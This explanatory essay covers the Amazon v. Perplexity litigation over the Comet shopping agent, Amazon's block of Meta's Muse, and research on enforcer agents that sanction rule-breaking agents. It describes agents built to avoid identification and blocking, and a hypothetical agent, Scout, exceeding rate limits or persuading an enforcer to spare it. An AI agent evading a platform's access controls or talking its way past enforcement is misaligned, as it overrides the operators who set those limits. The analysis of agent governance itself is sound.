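Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith described how the Assistant works in his appeals court opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). Suppose the woman who wants a camera lens uses the Assistant to look for one, this time on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of her browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Her browser, signed in to her Amazon account, requests the pages from Amazon.

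Amazon and Perplexity had been arguing about agents for a year before they went to court. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises Amazon's account. In November 2024 Amazon complained about "Buy with Pro", a feature that placed customers' orders through Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon alleges that Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had settled terms, then broke the agreement.

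Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that its agents weren't welcome. Perplexity chose not to give the Assistant a user-agent string that would have identified it and made it easy to block. Amazon still identified and blocked the Assistant at first. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string, and the appeals court did not settle the point.

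On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyers accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon, 2025). Amazon sued within days, arguing that trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" is just as unlawful (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity had already called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

At a hearing in March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco indicated that the decision was close. She then granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and that it sent private account information to Perplexity's servers.

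The order against Perplexity never took effect, although Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported that the company had to stop shopping on Amazon for the time being. Chesney suspended the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal, which it did the next day. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then extended the suspension until it had ruled.

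When three judges heard the appeal in June, one worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the order under a decades-old law (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*). In August they cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to Chesney. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

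### Who accessed Amazon's computers?

Amazon sued under the federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and under a similar California statute. For its CFAA claim, it has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, had no authorization or went beyond it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The appeals court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove access, so it didn't discuss the other requirements. Smith reasoned as follows:

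1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The word covers people and companies. The Assistant is a tool, however advanced, so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon.
2. Perplexity is a company, so it could still violate the CFAA by using the Assistant to access Amazon. To access a computer is to enter it, according to the Supreme Court in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).
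3. Only the browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and return instructions, but they never contact Amazon's servers directly.
4. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not, by themselves, amount to entering Amazon's computers. It is the user who enters them, with the Assistant's help.
5. If the statute is ambiguous, the rule of lenity applies, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law and its words mean the same in a civil suit, so Perplexity gets the benefit of the doubt.

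The technical description comes from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supports Perplexity. Mozilla and three other organisations joined the brief. Smith noted that the companies' own accounts agreed with this description on the main point.

The claim that the woman accesses Amazon is easy to accept when she opens the site herself, but less obvious for the clicks that follow, because Perplexity's servers help choose them. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari displays pages passively, while the Assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers. Smith wrote that on other facts Perplexity might "exercise control over the Assistant in such a way as to gain entry", but he didn't say how much control that would take.

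A developer's liability may therefore depend largely on whose computer runs the browser. Google-Agent runs on Google's infrastructure, so Google's machines contact the sites it visits. A court could find that Google accesses those sites, even if the agent does the same thing the Assistant does for a Comet user. This distinction seems odd because Congress wrote the law to stop people from breaking into computers and didn't write it to decide who may use software to shop.

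Smith also worried that if Perplexity were guilty of hacking, the woman might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting, and he thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted that. His own reading raises a similar problem, because if she is the one who accesses Amazon, she may not be authorized to do it with an agent that Amazon has forbidden. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments appended to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) whether Amazon could sue users under the same statutes. Smith's remark about Congress suggests that a court would be reluctant to allow such suits under the CFAA.

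The reasoning about the California statute is less convincing. That law also applies to a person who "causes" a computer to be accessed, and its definition of access includes causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers arguably do this when they direct the Assistant's clicks. Smith accepted that the California definition might be broader, but answered that the law still concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and concluded that this was the user. He did not explain why Perplexity couldn't also be a cause.

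### How earlier cases fit

Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. For a promotion, it had messages sent to users' friends through Facebook, and it continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. The court held it liable under the CFAA, even though users had agreed to share the promotion.

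Power's case looks a lot like that of Comet, which also had its users' permission and an explicit refusal from the platform. Smith distinguished the earlier case because the court had focused on authorization and assumed access without discussing it, although he conceded that the court's wording implied that Power had accessed Facebook's computers. He wrote that the two cases differ "in several respects", but he spelled out only this one there.

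McCarthy, who had called Chesney's decision a "shockingly poor effort", thinks the Ninth Circuit replaced a bad precedent with a better one. He notes that the court did not overrule *Power Ventures*, so a platform can still use that case against a developer whose own servers clearly access the platform's computers.

Perplexity preferred *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court decision. BrandTotal's browser extension recorded data that Facebook had already sent to its users and passed it on to BrandTotal. The judge found that the extension didn't access Meta's servers, since it only collected what users received anyway. Smith didn't think the decision settled the matter, because the Assistant appears to do more than collect data passively.

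The definition of access comes from *Van Buren*, a case about a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that his improper motive didn't make the search a violation of the CFAA. It worried that a broader reading would criminalise a great deal of ordinary computer use, including by employees who break workplace rules. That is a reason to doubt that a customer violates the CFAA merely by breaking a shop's terms of service.

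### What the ruling doesn't decide

Smith limited the decision to access under two statutes, for one product, on the evidence the two companies had filed. Because the appeal was about a preliminary injunction, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win. Federal courts elsewhere in the country don't have to follow the decision. The court did not consider tort claims, which are civil claims for wrongs such as trespass. In a footnote, Smith added that the outcome "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms of service for users.

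Some coverage missed these limits. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) claims in its subtitle that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". The court considered only two statutes and left open how they would apply to different facts. More importantly, a website doesn't normally need a statute to turn a visitor away. Amazon lost the injunction ordering Perplexity to keep out, but the court didn't order Amazon to let Perplexity in. MediaPost wrote that the decision "allows Perplexity to shop on Amazon.com", which is true only in the sense that the injunction no longer prevents it.

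### Blocking an agent without a court order

On 20 September 2026, ten days after the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider, Amazon started blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta that shops, books appointments and handles e-mail. Meta had launched Muse on 8 September and had declined Amazon's request to remove Amazon from the service. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon got a popup saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the Conditions of Use, as Bishop (2026) first reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

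Amazon could not have blocked Muse with robots.txt, even if Meta had promised to obey the file. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) found that Amazon's file barred 99 named agents from the whole site, including three of Meta's, but Meta had published no name for Muse that Amazon could list. Meta had written that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity", because the agent uses an ordinary browser. Amazon evidently recognised at least some of these visits anyway.

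Amazon might also have a stronger CFAA case against Muse than against Comet. Meta says Muse runs inside a secure virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. If that machine runs on Meta's servers, Meta can't argue that its computers never contact Amazon's. Amazon has not said whether it will sue.

Courts can limit a platform's freedom to block. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a district judge ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking a company that scraped its members' public profiles, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that preliminary order in 2022. But anyone could read those profiles without signing in, whereas the Assistant uses password-protected accounts. hiQ's victory didn't last, because the district judge later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

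Competition law can also limit a dominant platform's freedom to shut out agents. Meta's ban on general-purpose chatbots on WhatsApp led to antitrust investigations in several countries.

### Contract claims

Amazon objected that Meta had never told it about Muse, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that Muse appears to store customers' credentials. Amazon's popup referred to conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Search Engine Journal points out that Amazon's complaints were all about Meta, while the contract it cited binds the shopper.

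Amazon could sue the woman who asked for the lens, but it would gain little. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate the platform for what it lost, and Amazon loses almost nothing when it sells a lens at the advertised price. It would also have to sue its own customers one at a time. The contract is more useful as grounds for warning her, cancelling the order or closing her account.

A platform will find it harder to enforce a contract against a developer that hasn't accepted it, but developers sometimes have. Perplexity, for instance, would have had to open the Prime accounts behind "Buy with Pro", and employees who test an agent on Amazon may use their own accounts. A platform could also accuse a developer of inducing customers to break their contracts, which is a tort. It would have to show that the developer knew about the contract and meant to cause the breach. A developer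 that has received a letter from the platform's lawyers would find it hard to claim that it didn't know.

The day after it blocked Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, writes that both moves relied on contract law rather than hacking law. In the new complaint, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that "its own servers contradicted". If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did contact the store directly, it will undermine the factual basis of the August decision.

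Perplexity asked Judge Chesney to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December, the judge had narrowed the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

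Both outcomes are compatible with the August ruling. An employer may be responsible for what an employee does on Amazon at work, even though the employee is the one who opens the site. The appeals court's account of who accesses Amazon was about a browser running on the user's own machine, so a mobile version that works differently could lead to a different answer. Surviving a motion to dismiss means only that a claim can proceed, and Amazon still has to prove it.

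### Trespass to chattels

A platform can also argue that an agent trespasses on its servers. The tort of trespass to chattels protects movable property, such as a car or a computer, against interference that falls short of theft. The claim doesn't require a contract, so a platform can bring it directly against a developer.

eBay won the best-known case of this kind, *eBay v. Bidder's Edge*, in 2000. Bidder's Edge ran a site that collected auction listings from eBay and its competitors so that buyers could search them together. Its software queried eBay about 100,000 times a day, which came to roughly 1.5% of the requests eBay received. A federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction against these automated queries. The load was small, but it used capacity that belonged to eBay, and the judge reasoned that other companies would do the same if the law let Bidder's Edge continue.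 Together they could slow eBay's system down or crash it.

Three years later, the California Supreme Court made such claims harder to win. In *Intel v. Hamidi*, a former Intel employee had sent e-mails criticising the company to thousands of its employees, and continued after Intel asked him to stop. The court held that this was not a trespass, because the messages neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their functioning. A platform that sues for trespass in California therefore has to prove this kind of harm, even if it told the visitor to leave.

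An agent that buys one lens doesn't impair anything. A developer whose agents check the same listing every few seconds for a million users might well impair the platform, which could cite that load in court. But the claim would depend on the number of requests, so the developer might defeat it by slowing its agents down. Trespass law therefore helps a platform much more against mass scraping than against an agent that shops at roughly human speed.

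Goldman's comments on McCarthy's article discuss *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), which combines several of these theories. As he understands the facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets and relayed their requests through many network addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won on several grounds. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in August might suggest that only the brokers had accessed Ticketmaster. Goldman suggests that the cases could be reconciled by holding a developer responsible once it does enough to help its users, but he warns that nobody knows where that line is and that finding it will be expensive.

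Platforms are also still suing the companies behind automated traffic in cases with different facts. In December 2026 a New York federal judge largely refused to dismiss Reddit's suit against Oxylabs, which Reddit accuses of scraping for Perplexity. Koenig (2026) reports in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* that the judge saw no reason to excuse Oxylabs merely because its service also has legitimate uses or because it is based in Lithuania.

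### The case for letting platforms refuse

People disagree about whether a platform should be able to refuse an agent that does only what its user could do by hand, whatever the current law allows. Amazon's most persuasive argument is about consent. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said apps that buy from other businesses should "operate openly" and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to participate. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (The Business Times, 2026) reports her as saying that delivery apps and online travel agencies normally need the other business to opt in.

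The comparison with delivery apps is imperfect. A delivery app lists the restaurant on its own menu and stands between the restaurant and the diner, while the Assistant is more like someone the diner sends to the counter to order from the ordinary menu. Amazon also follows a looser standard when it does the buying. According to Digital Trends, Amazon told reporters that its feature for shopping on other companies' sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out, so a brand must object to be excluded. However, Amazon did object to Comet and Muse, and neither developer withdrew its agent.

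The security argument is reasonable in principle, since an agent signed in to a user's account can see the order history and may be able to spend money. But Amazon's evidence against Comet was weak. Its expert listed several risks, but only one involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said it had addressed the risks and that the expert had been unable to reproduce them fully. Smith concluded that the evidence gave limited support to Amazon's claim.

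Later events have given users some reason to worry about privacy. Two Comet users sued Perplexity on 27 November 2026, alleging that the browser sent the company the full address of every page they visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026) notes that no court has ruled on the allegations. Even if they are true, the main victims are Comet's users, who could switch browsers if they knew. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details and that it asks for confirmation before sensitive actions.

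Amazon also says that agents make shopping worse because they may miss the best price or delivery option and they bypass recommendations based on a customer's history. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, complained in 2026 that agents often get prices and other data wrong. Smith wasn't persuaded that Amazon would lose much goodwill as a result, because customers who choose to use the Assistant may blame it for its mistakes. Customers can also stop using an agent that shops badly. Amazon has a better case when the mistakes lead to returns and disputes that its own staff have to handle.

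Chesney treated the time Amazon employees spent building tools to detect and block Comet as a cost. The appeals court left open whether that time counts as a loss under the CFAA. Either way, it is a poor argument for a right to exclude, because Amazon would have saved the time by letting the agent in. The cost of serving automated traffic is a stronger argument, especially for small sites.

### The case for letting users choose

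Perplexity's spokesperson Jesse Dwyer described the case as a fight for the right of internet users "to choose whatever AI they want", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), two civil-liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the injunction against Perplexity.

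The basic argument is that the woman may look at the listings, compare them and buy a lens, so she should be free to do this herself or through an agent. She already chooses her browser without Amazon's approval. The choice matters more for some people, such as those who are blind or can't use a mouse. They may find it much easier to tell an agent what to buy than to work through a crowded page, and a shop that blocks the agent takes that help away. A platform could provide its own accessible agent, but its customers would then need a different one for every shop.

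Competition is the other main concern. Amazon sells its own AI shopping tools, and Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that the ban was meant to stifle rivals, according to Law360's summary of the appeal, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Perplexity also said that Amazon dislikes agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Amazon could fairly reply that advertising helps to pay for the store, but customers may want an agent that ignores paid placements, and then their interests conflict with Amazon's.

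Market pressure may solve part of the problem. Consumers mostly use agents to research products and still make the purchases themselves, so for now Amazon loses few sales by blocking agents. If more people delegate purchases, their agents could go to shops that admit them. A small shop that blocks agents would then lose sales quickly. Amazon might not, because many customers will shop by hand rather than give up Amazon.

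One possible compromise would give an agent the same access as its user if it identifies itself, keeps to a reasonable pace and stays within what the user has authorised. Platforms have good reasons to object. Even if every agent moves at a human pace, far more of them may visit, because checking fifty shops takes the user no effort. Somebody also has to pay when an agent misreads a listing. And a right of access would force a shop to deal with companies it distrusts, when it would rather choose its partners and negotiate terms.

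Charges and rate limits could deal with much of the extra traffic, and delegation tokens could help show whether a bad purchase was the agent's fault. None of these measures resolves the objection about choosing partners. That objection seems strong enough to justify a small shop's refusal, since the user can buy her lens elsewhere. It is weaker for a marketplace that has few real substitutes and offers its own agent, because its refusals help determine which agents people use. Competition law, which covers market power, is better suited than a law against hacking to distinguishing these two cases.

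The platforms could also settle some of this by negotiation. Jassy said in April that Amazon was talking to the companies behind shopping agents about "something that works for customers and all the companies". Bishop (2026) asks in *Amazon's fight with Meta* whether the big platforms will agree on rules and how money will change hands.

Any such agreement would probably require developers to identify their agents, as Amazon already demands. Developers currently gain little by doing so, because Amazon's robots.txt file bars agents that have published a name, including Google's GoogleAgent-Shopping, while unnamed agents at least have a chance of getting in.

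## How can one agent sanction another?

A platform can delegate some enforcement to other agents. An *enforcer agent* monitors others for norm violations and either applies sanctions or asks someone else to. Researchers in multi-agent systems have described in some detail how such an agent could work, though mostly for programs much simpler than today's language models.

Suppose twenty AI agents from different developers share a service that looks up second-hand prices and allows each agent 60 requests a minute. One agent, Scout, works for a woman who wants a camera lens. Scout sends 140 requests in one minute, which slows down the other agents' searches.

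### Governors

One solution is to stop Scout after its sixtieth request, as an *electronic institution* would. In *Communicating Open Systems*, d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues explain that electronic institutions coordinate software agents much as ordinary institutions coordinate people. An electronic auction house, for example, might divide its business into scenes, such as registration and bidding, and allow only certain messages in each.

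A program called a governor stands between each agent and the institution. It receives every message the agent sends, checks it against its own copy of the institution's current state, and passes it on only if the rules allow it at that moment. If a buyer bids before the auctioneer has opened the lot, the governor drops the bid and nobody else sees it. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presents general-purpose software for running such institutions. A designer specifies the rules in a companion tool, and the software can then enforce them for an auction, a price service or any other institution.

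Scout's governor would pass 60 requests and reject the other 80. This is regimentation, so Scout never breaks the limit and nobody has to punish it. Platforms do something similar when they answer excess requests with an error code. A rejection can help the agent if it comes with an explanation. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) cites an experiment in which SWE-agent, a coding agent, did worse without a check that rejected its invalid edits and described the errors.

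A governor works without access to an agent's internals, so it can regulate an agent that a stranger wrote. But it controls only the messages that pass through it. Scout's developer could get around the limit by registering more accounts, each with its own governor. If the service also prohibited reselling its prices, no governor could stop Scout from selling them by e-mail. The designer of a closed system can prevent such workarounds by building every agent and every connection, but Kampik and colleagues note that nobody has central control over the agents on the web. The price service can't build the limit into Scout either, since it has no access to Scout's model or prompt.

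### From violation to sanction

A service that can't prevent every violation needs a way to respond to the ones that happen. Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues (2016), in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, divide the response into five jobs, which they call capabilities:

- The **Detector** notices an action and works out whether a norm applies to it and whether the action complies.
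- The **Evaluator** decides whether to respond and which sanction to use.
- The **Executor** applies the sanction.
- The **Controller** records what happened and watches whether the sanction worked.
- The **Legislator** changes the norms and sanctions in the light of that record.

One agent can do all five jobs, or several agents can share them. The agents use two stores of information: De Jure, which holds the norms, the possible sanctions and the links between them, and De Facto, which holds the history of violations, sanctions and results. Enforcement can differ from the norms. For example, if the limit is 60 requests but no enforcer acts on fewer than 80, the Legislator can see this in the De Facto store and either raise the limit or tell the enforcers to be stricter.

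The Evaluator has the most discretion, and this is where Nardin and colleagues depart furthest from earlier work. Many earlier systems attached a fixed penalty to each norm and applied it automatically, so nobody could let an offender off. Nardin and colleagues illustrate the Evaluator's discretion with three neighbours who sell their spare solar power together. Their broker pays $0.05 per kilowatt-hour if they supply at least 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a month, and $0.02 otherwise. Each neighbour promises 350. Mary's panels break down because she skipped the recommended servicing. If her panels produced nothing, the other two would get $14 for their 700 kilowatt-hours instead of $35.

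John has had good experiences with Mary and treats the failure as an exception. Joseph has no experience with her, so he looks at how people usually respond and decides to tell others that she is unreliable. The same violation thus brings no sanction from one neighbour and a damaging one from the other. Nardin and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage. It suits neighbours, but a company that pays for access to a service may prefer to know the penalty for a violation in advance. De Lima, Nardin and Sichman (2018), who built the process into software called *Gavel*, concede that its main disadvantages are limited control and unpredictable results.

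### Kinds of sanction

A sanction can be material, reputational or emotional. A material sanction changes what an agent has, such as its money or access, while a reputational sanction changes what others believe about it. Emotional sanctions, such as guilt and shame, matter a great deal among people, but a developer has little reason to rely on them to restrain Scout.

Nardin and colleagues use a finer classification. They sort sanctions by their purpose, by whether a recognised authority issues them, by whether agents direct them at themselves or at others, and by whether they reward or penalise. They also separate direct sanctions, which affect the offender immediately, from indirect ones, which work by changing how others treat it. Finally, they ask whether the offender can easily notice the sanction. Some possible responses to Scout would fall into these categories:

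| Response | Purpose | Direct or indirect | Would Scout notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a message explaining the limit | Guidance | Direct | Yes |
| Charge $5 | Punishment | Direct | Yes |
| Cut the limit to 20 a minute for an hour | Incapacitation | Direct | Yes |
| Tell other agents that Scout is a nuisance | Punishment | Indirect | Probably not |

Good conduct can also lead to sanctions in this sense. If Scout stayed within the limit for a month, the service could give it a discount (a reward) or raise its limit to 90 (enablement, which gives an agent more opportunity to behave well).

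Incapacitation resembles regimentation because both make a violation impossible. But incapacitation is a response to an agent's conduct and, in this classification, lasts for a limited time, so a permanent ban doesn't quite fit either category.

An enforcer may prefer a sanction that the offender won't notice, to avoid retaliation. But then Scout can't connect the loss of its partners with the 140 requests, so it has no reason to slow down. Telling the offender about the norm also seems to improve compliance. Nardin and colleagues describe a simulation by Andrighetto and Villatoro in which a penalty that also signalled the norm's importance produced more compliance than a penalty alone. The $5 charge should therefore come with the message in the first row.

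### Norms and sanctions in NPL(s)

An enforcer agent needs the rules in a form it can process. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) propose such a language, NPL(s), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*. It extends the Normative Programming Language, in which a designer had to write each sanction as another obligation. Some other languages make the sanction part of the norm, but NPL(s) defines sanction rules separately, and each norm lists the sanction rules that may follow from it.

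Suppose that the price service appoints an enforcer agent called Warden. Its rules could look like this:

```
norm n1: minute_open(A, M)
   -> obligation(A, true, within_limit(A, M), '61 seconds')
   if unfulfilled: warn(A), slow(A) .

norm n2: sanction(A, cut_limit(20))
   -> obligation(warden, true, limit_set(A, 20), '10 seconds')
   if unfulfilled: dismiss .

sanction-rule warn(A): earlier_violations(A, 0)
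   -> sanction(A, warning) .

sanction-rule slow(A): earlier_violations(A, N) & N > 0
                       & not emergency(A)
   -> sanction(A, cut_limit(20)) .

sanction-rule dismiss -> sanction(warden, remove_from_post) .
```

Norm n1 creates a new obligation for each agent, A, at the start of each minute, M. An obligation has four parts: the agent that owes it, a condition that must stay true for it to remain in force (here "true"), the state the agent must bring about, and a deadline. As soon as a minute ends, the service adds the fact "within_limit" for every agent that sent 60 requests or fewer. If that fact is missing 61 seconds after the minute began, the obligation is unfulfilled and the two sanction rules named in n1 apply.

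Each sanction rule has its own condition. A first offender gets a warning. A repeat offender has its limit cut to 20, unless it is in an emergency, such as checking prices for an urgent product recall. A repeat offender in an emergency gets no sanction, because neither condition holds. Since the sanction rules are separate from the norm, the service can make them milder without changing the limit, or use the same rules for another norm.

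Here is what happens to Scout, which already has one violation on record:

1. At 10:00 a new minute starts, and n1 obliges Scout to stay within the limit.
2. Scout sends 140 requests. At 10:01 the service adds no "within_limit" fact for it, and a second later the obligation is unfulfilled.
3. The program checks both sanction rules. The warning doesn't apply, because this isn't Scout's first violation. Scout has no emergency, so the program creates the sanction "cut_limit(20)".
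4. This sanction triggers n2, which gives Warden ten seconds to apply it. Warden lowers Scout's limit and sends Scout a message that states the rule and says when the normal limit will return.
5. Warden records the sanction and restores the limit an hour later.
6. Warden then watches what Scout does.

Warden can't learn anything from Scout's good behaviour during the hour, because Scout couldn't have sent more than 20 requests a minute anyway. The days after that are more informative. In Gavel, a Controller can score a sanction's effect on a scale such as −1 to 1, and it might give a 1 for a week without violations. Even that score could be wrong, since the woman may have just bought her lens. A better test would be to compare many offenders whose limits Warden cut with similar ones that received only a warning. If the cuts made no difference, a Legislator could abolish them.

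Norm n2 also covers the case where Warden does nothing. Yan and colleagues include a similar rule in their example, in which an agent called bob must collect a fine from an agent called alice within two seconds. If bob fails, the program orders his removal from the system. The program only works out which sanctions are due, so an agent, an organisation or the environment has to carry them out. Yan and colleagues assume that the environment can remove bob. To avoid an endless chain of enforcers punishing enforcers, a designer needs a final mechanism that can't refuse to act. For Warden, this could be ordinary code that revokes Warden's access to the service's controls.

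### Inside the enforcer agent

Yan and colleagues also built an agent that can use these rules. It follows a common design, with beliefs about the world, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it is carrying out). They added an engine that reads the NPL(s) program once, compares it with the agent's beliefs, and adds its conclusions to those beliefs. When Warden's engine adds the belief that Scout's limit should be cut, that belief triggers a plan to cut it.

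The engine serves as the Detector. The developer writes the other capabilities as plans and can leave out any that the agent doesn't need. The NPL(s) program is the De Jure store, and the agent's beliefs about past sanctions are the De Facto store. Two enforcers with the same norms can therefore respond differently if their histories or plans differ.

The engine creates every sanction whose condition holds. If the developer wants Warden to use judgement, they have to write it into the conditions or the plans, and it is hard to list every good excuse beforehand. A language model could instead read Scout's explanation and decide whether it amounts to an emergency, while ordinary code keeps the count. Scout could then try to persuade the model not to sanction it.

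### The yogurt plant

Yan and colleagues tested the design on myJoghurt, a laboratory plant that fills bottles with liquids such as yogurt and milk. A plant agent assigns each order to a unit agent, which runs a filling station. A valve agent at the station estimates how fast the liquid will flow and decides how long to keep the valve open. Its estimate can be wrong because liquids differ and residue can clog the valve. The main norm requires the unit agent to fill each bottle with the right liquid, to a level within a set range.

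After each bottle, the unit agent checks how far the level was off and updates its *image* of the valve agent, meaning its assessment based on direct experience. The plant agent keeps a similar image of each unit agent. They can apply five sanctions:

| Enforcer | Target | Sanction | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit agent | Valve agent | Adjust its estimate of the flow | Poor image |
| Unit agent | Valve agent | Start the valve's self-cleaning | Three violations in a row |
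| Plant agent | Unit agent | Adjust the unit agent's image | Poor image |
| Plant agent | Unit agent | Stop giving it orders | Five violations in a row |
| Plant agent | Unit agent | Ask a person to repair the station | Five violations in a row |

The case shows that the language and agent design can express a chain of increasingly serious responses, in which one agent sanctions the agent below it. Yan and colleagues implemented the system but reported no measurements and left trials in the real plant for later. They also omitted the Controller and the Legislator, so nothing in this version checks whether a sanction worked or revises the rules. They describe the loss of orders as permanent and give no step for readmitting a station after its repair.

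The plant is also an easy setting for enforcement. The valve agent gains nothing by underfilling a bottle, and the same designers control all the agents. Most of the sanctions are in effect repairs. When the unit agent corrects the flow estimate, the valve agent accepts the correction, whereas Scout's developer might respond to a lower limit by opening another account. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether sanctions would restrain agents with competing interests.

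### Three arrangements

Warden works for the price service, but other agents could do the enforcing instead.

**Enforcers appointed by the platform** have the best information and the most power. Warden can read the service's logs and change Scout's limit. Nardin and colleagues describe several systems of this kind. In one, by Modgil and colleagues, observer agents inspect particular actions and report violations to manager agents, which apply sanctions fixed in advance. In another, by Cardoso and Oliveira, a central authority raises fines when violations exceed a threshold and lowers them when violations fall below it. The fines reflect overall behaviour but not each offender's circumstances. An appointed enforcer also serves the platform's interests. If the price service had its own shopping agent, the service could tell Warden to ignore that agent's violations and pursue Scout's.

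**Peers**, the other nineteen agents, can't change Scout's limit, but they can warn one another about Scout or refuse to deal with it. Nardin and colleagues cite a system by Pinninck and colleagues in which agents share reports of misconduct and ostracise repeat offenders. Ostracism hurts an agent only if it needs the others. Scout would lose a useful source, for example, if the agents save requests by sharing prices they have already looked up.

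De Lima and colleagues used Gavel to simulate peers that could choose between punishment and gossip. Their 400 agents played a public goods game in groups of five for 100 rounds, starting with 50 tokens each. In every round, an agent could put one token into a common pot. The game tripled the pot and divided it equally among the group, so a contributor got back 0.6 of its token. A quarter of the agents always contributed and never sanctioned anyone, and another quarter never contributed or sanctioned. The other half might sanction when free-riders made up more than 20% of their group. Half of these agents always contributed, while the rest stopped contributing when they found too many free-riders.

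Punishment cost the punisher 0.2 or 1 token and the target 2 or 5, depending on the run. Gossip was free, but each agent could pass on only ten reports a round. De Lima and colleagues compared two ways of choosing between them:

- **Random:** the agent chose by chance.
- **Threshold:** the agent drew a random number between 0 and 1, punished if the free-rider's reputation was below it, and gossiped otherwise.

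With random choice, no more than 70% of agents contributed when punishment was low, but all of them did from about round 70 when it was high. With the threshold method, contributions reached 100% at every combination of costs, and under high punishment they did so earlier than with random choice. De Lima and colleagues conclude that agents enforce norms more effectively when they can reason about which sanction to use.

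However, the threshold method also leads to more punishment, which could explain some or all of the improvement. When an agent decides to sanction a free-rider with a reputation of 0.1, the free-rider faces a 90% chance of punishment, compared with 50% if the choice is a coin toss. The free-riders also couldn't reform, because they were programmed never to contribute. Contributions could reach 100% only after every free-rider had run out of tokens and left the game. So the simulation shows that peers can drive out incorrigible agents, but it doesn't test whether they can deter agents capable of changing.

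**Independent third parties** are most useful when the facts are in dispute. Suppose the service counted 140 requests but Scout logged 58. In a design by Daskalopulu and colleagues, which Nardin and colleagues summarise, each party to a contract keeps its own record of who owes what. If the records differ, both parties give their evidence to an arbitrator agent, which weighs it using a logic for uncertain claims and proposes a way for them to continue with the agreement. If it can't find one, the agreement ends and the parties may go to court.

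An arbitrator has no stake in the price service, so Scout's developer has more reason to trust its decision than Warden's. But the arbitrator has to rely on the evidence the parties supply, and it can't change Scout's limit unless the service has agreed to accept its rulings.

The three arrangements can work together. A peer could complain that the service is slow, Warden could check the log and cut Scout's limit, and an arbitrator could step in if Scout's developer disputed the count. Peers would then report what they observe without needing any power over Scout.

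### When enforcers see only part of what happens

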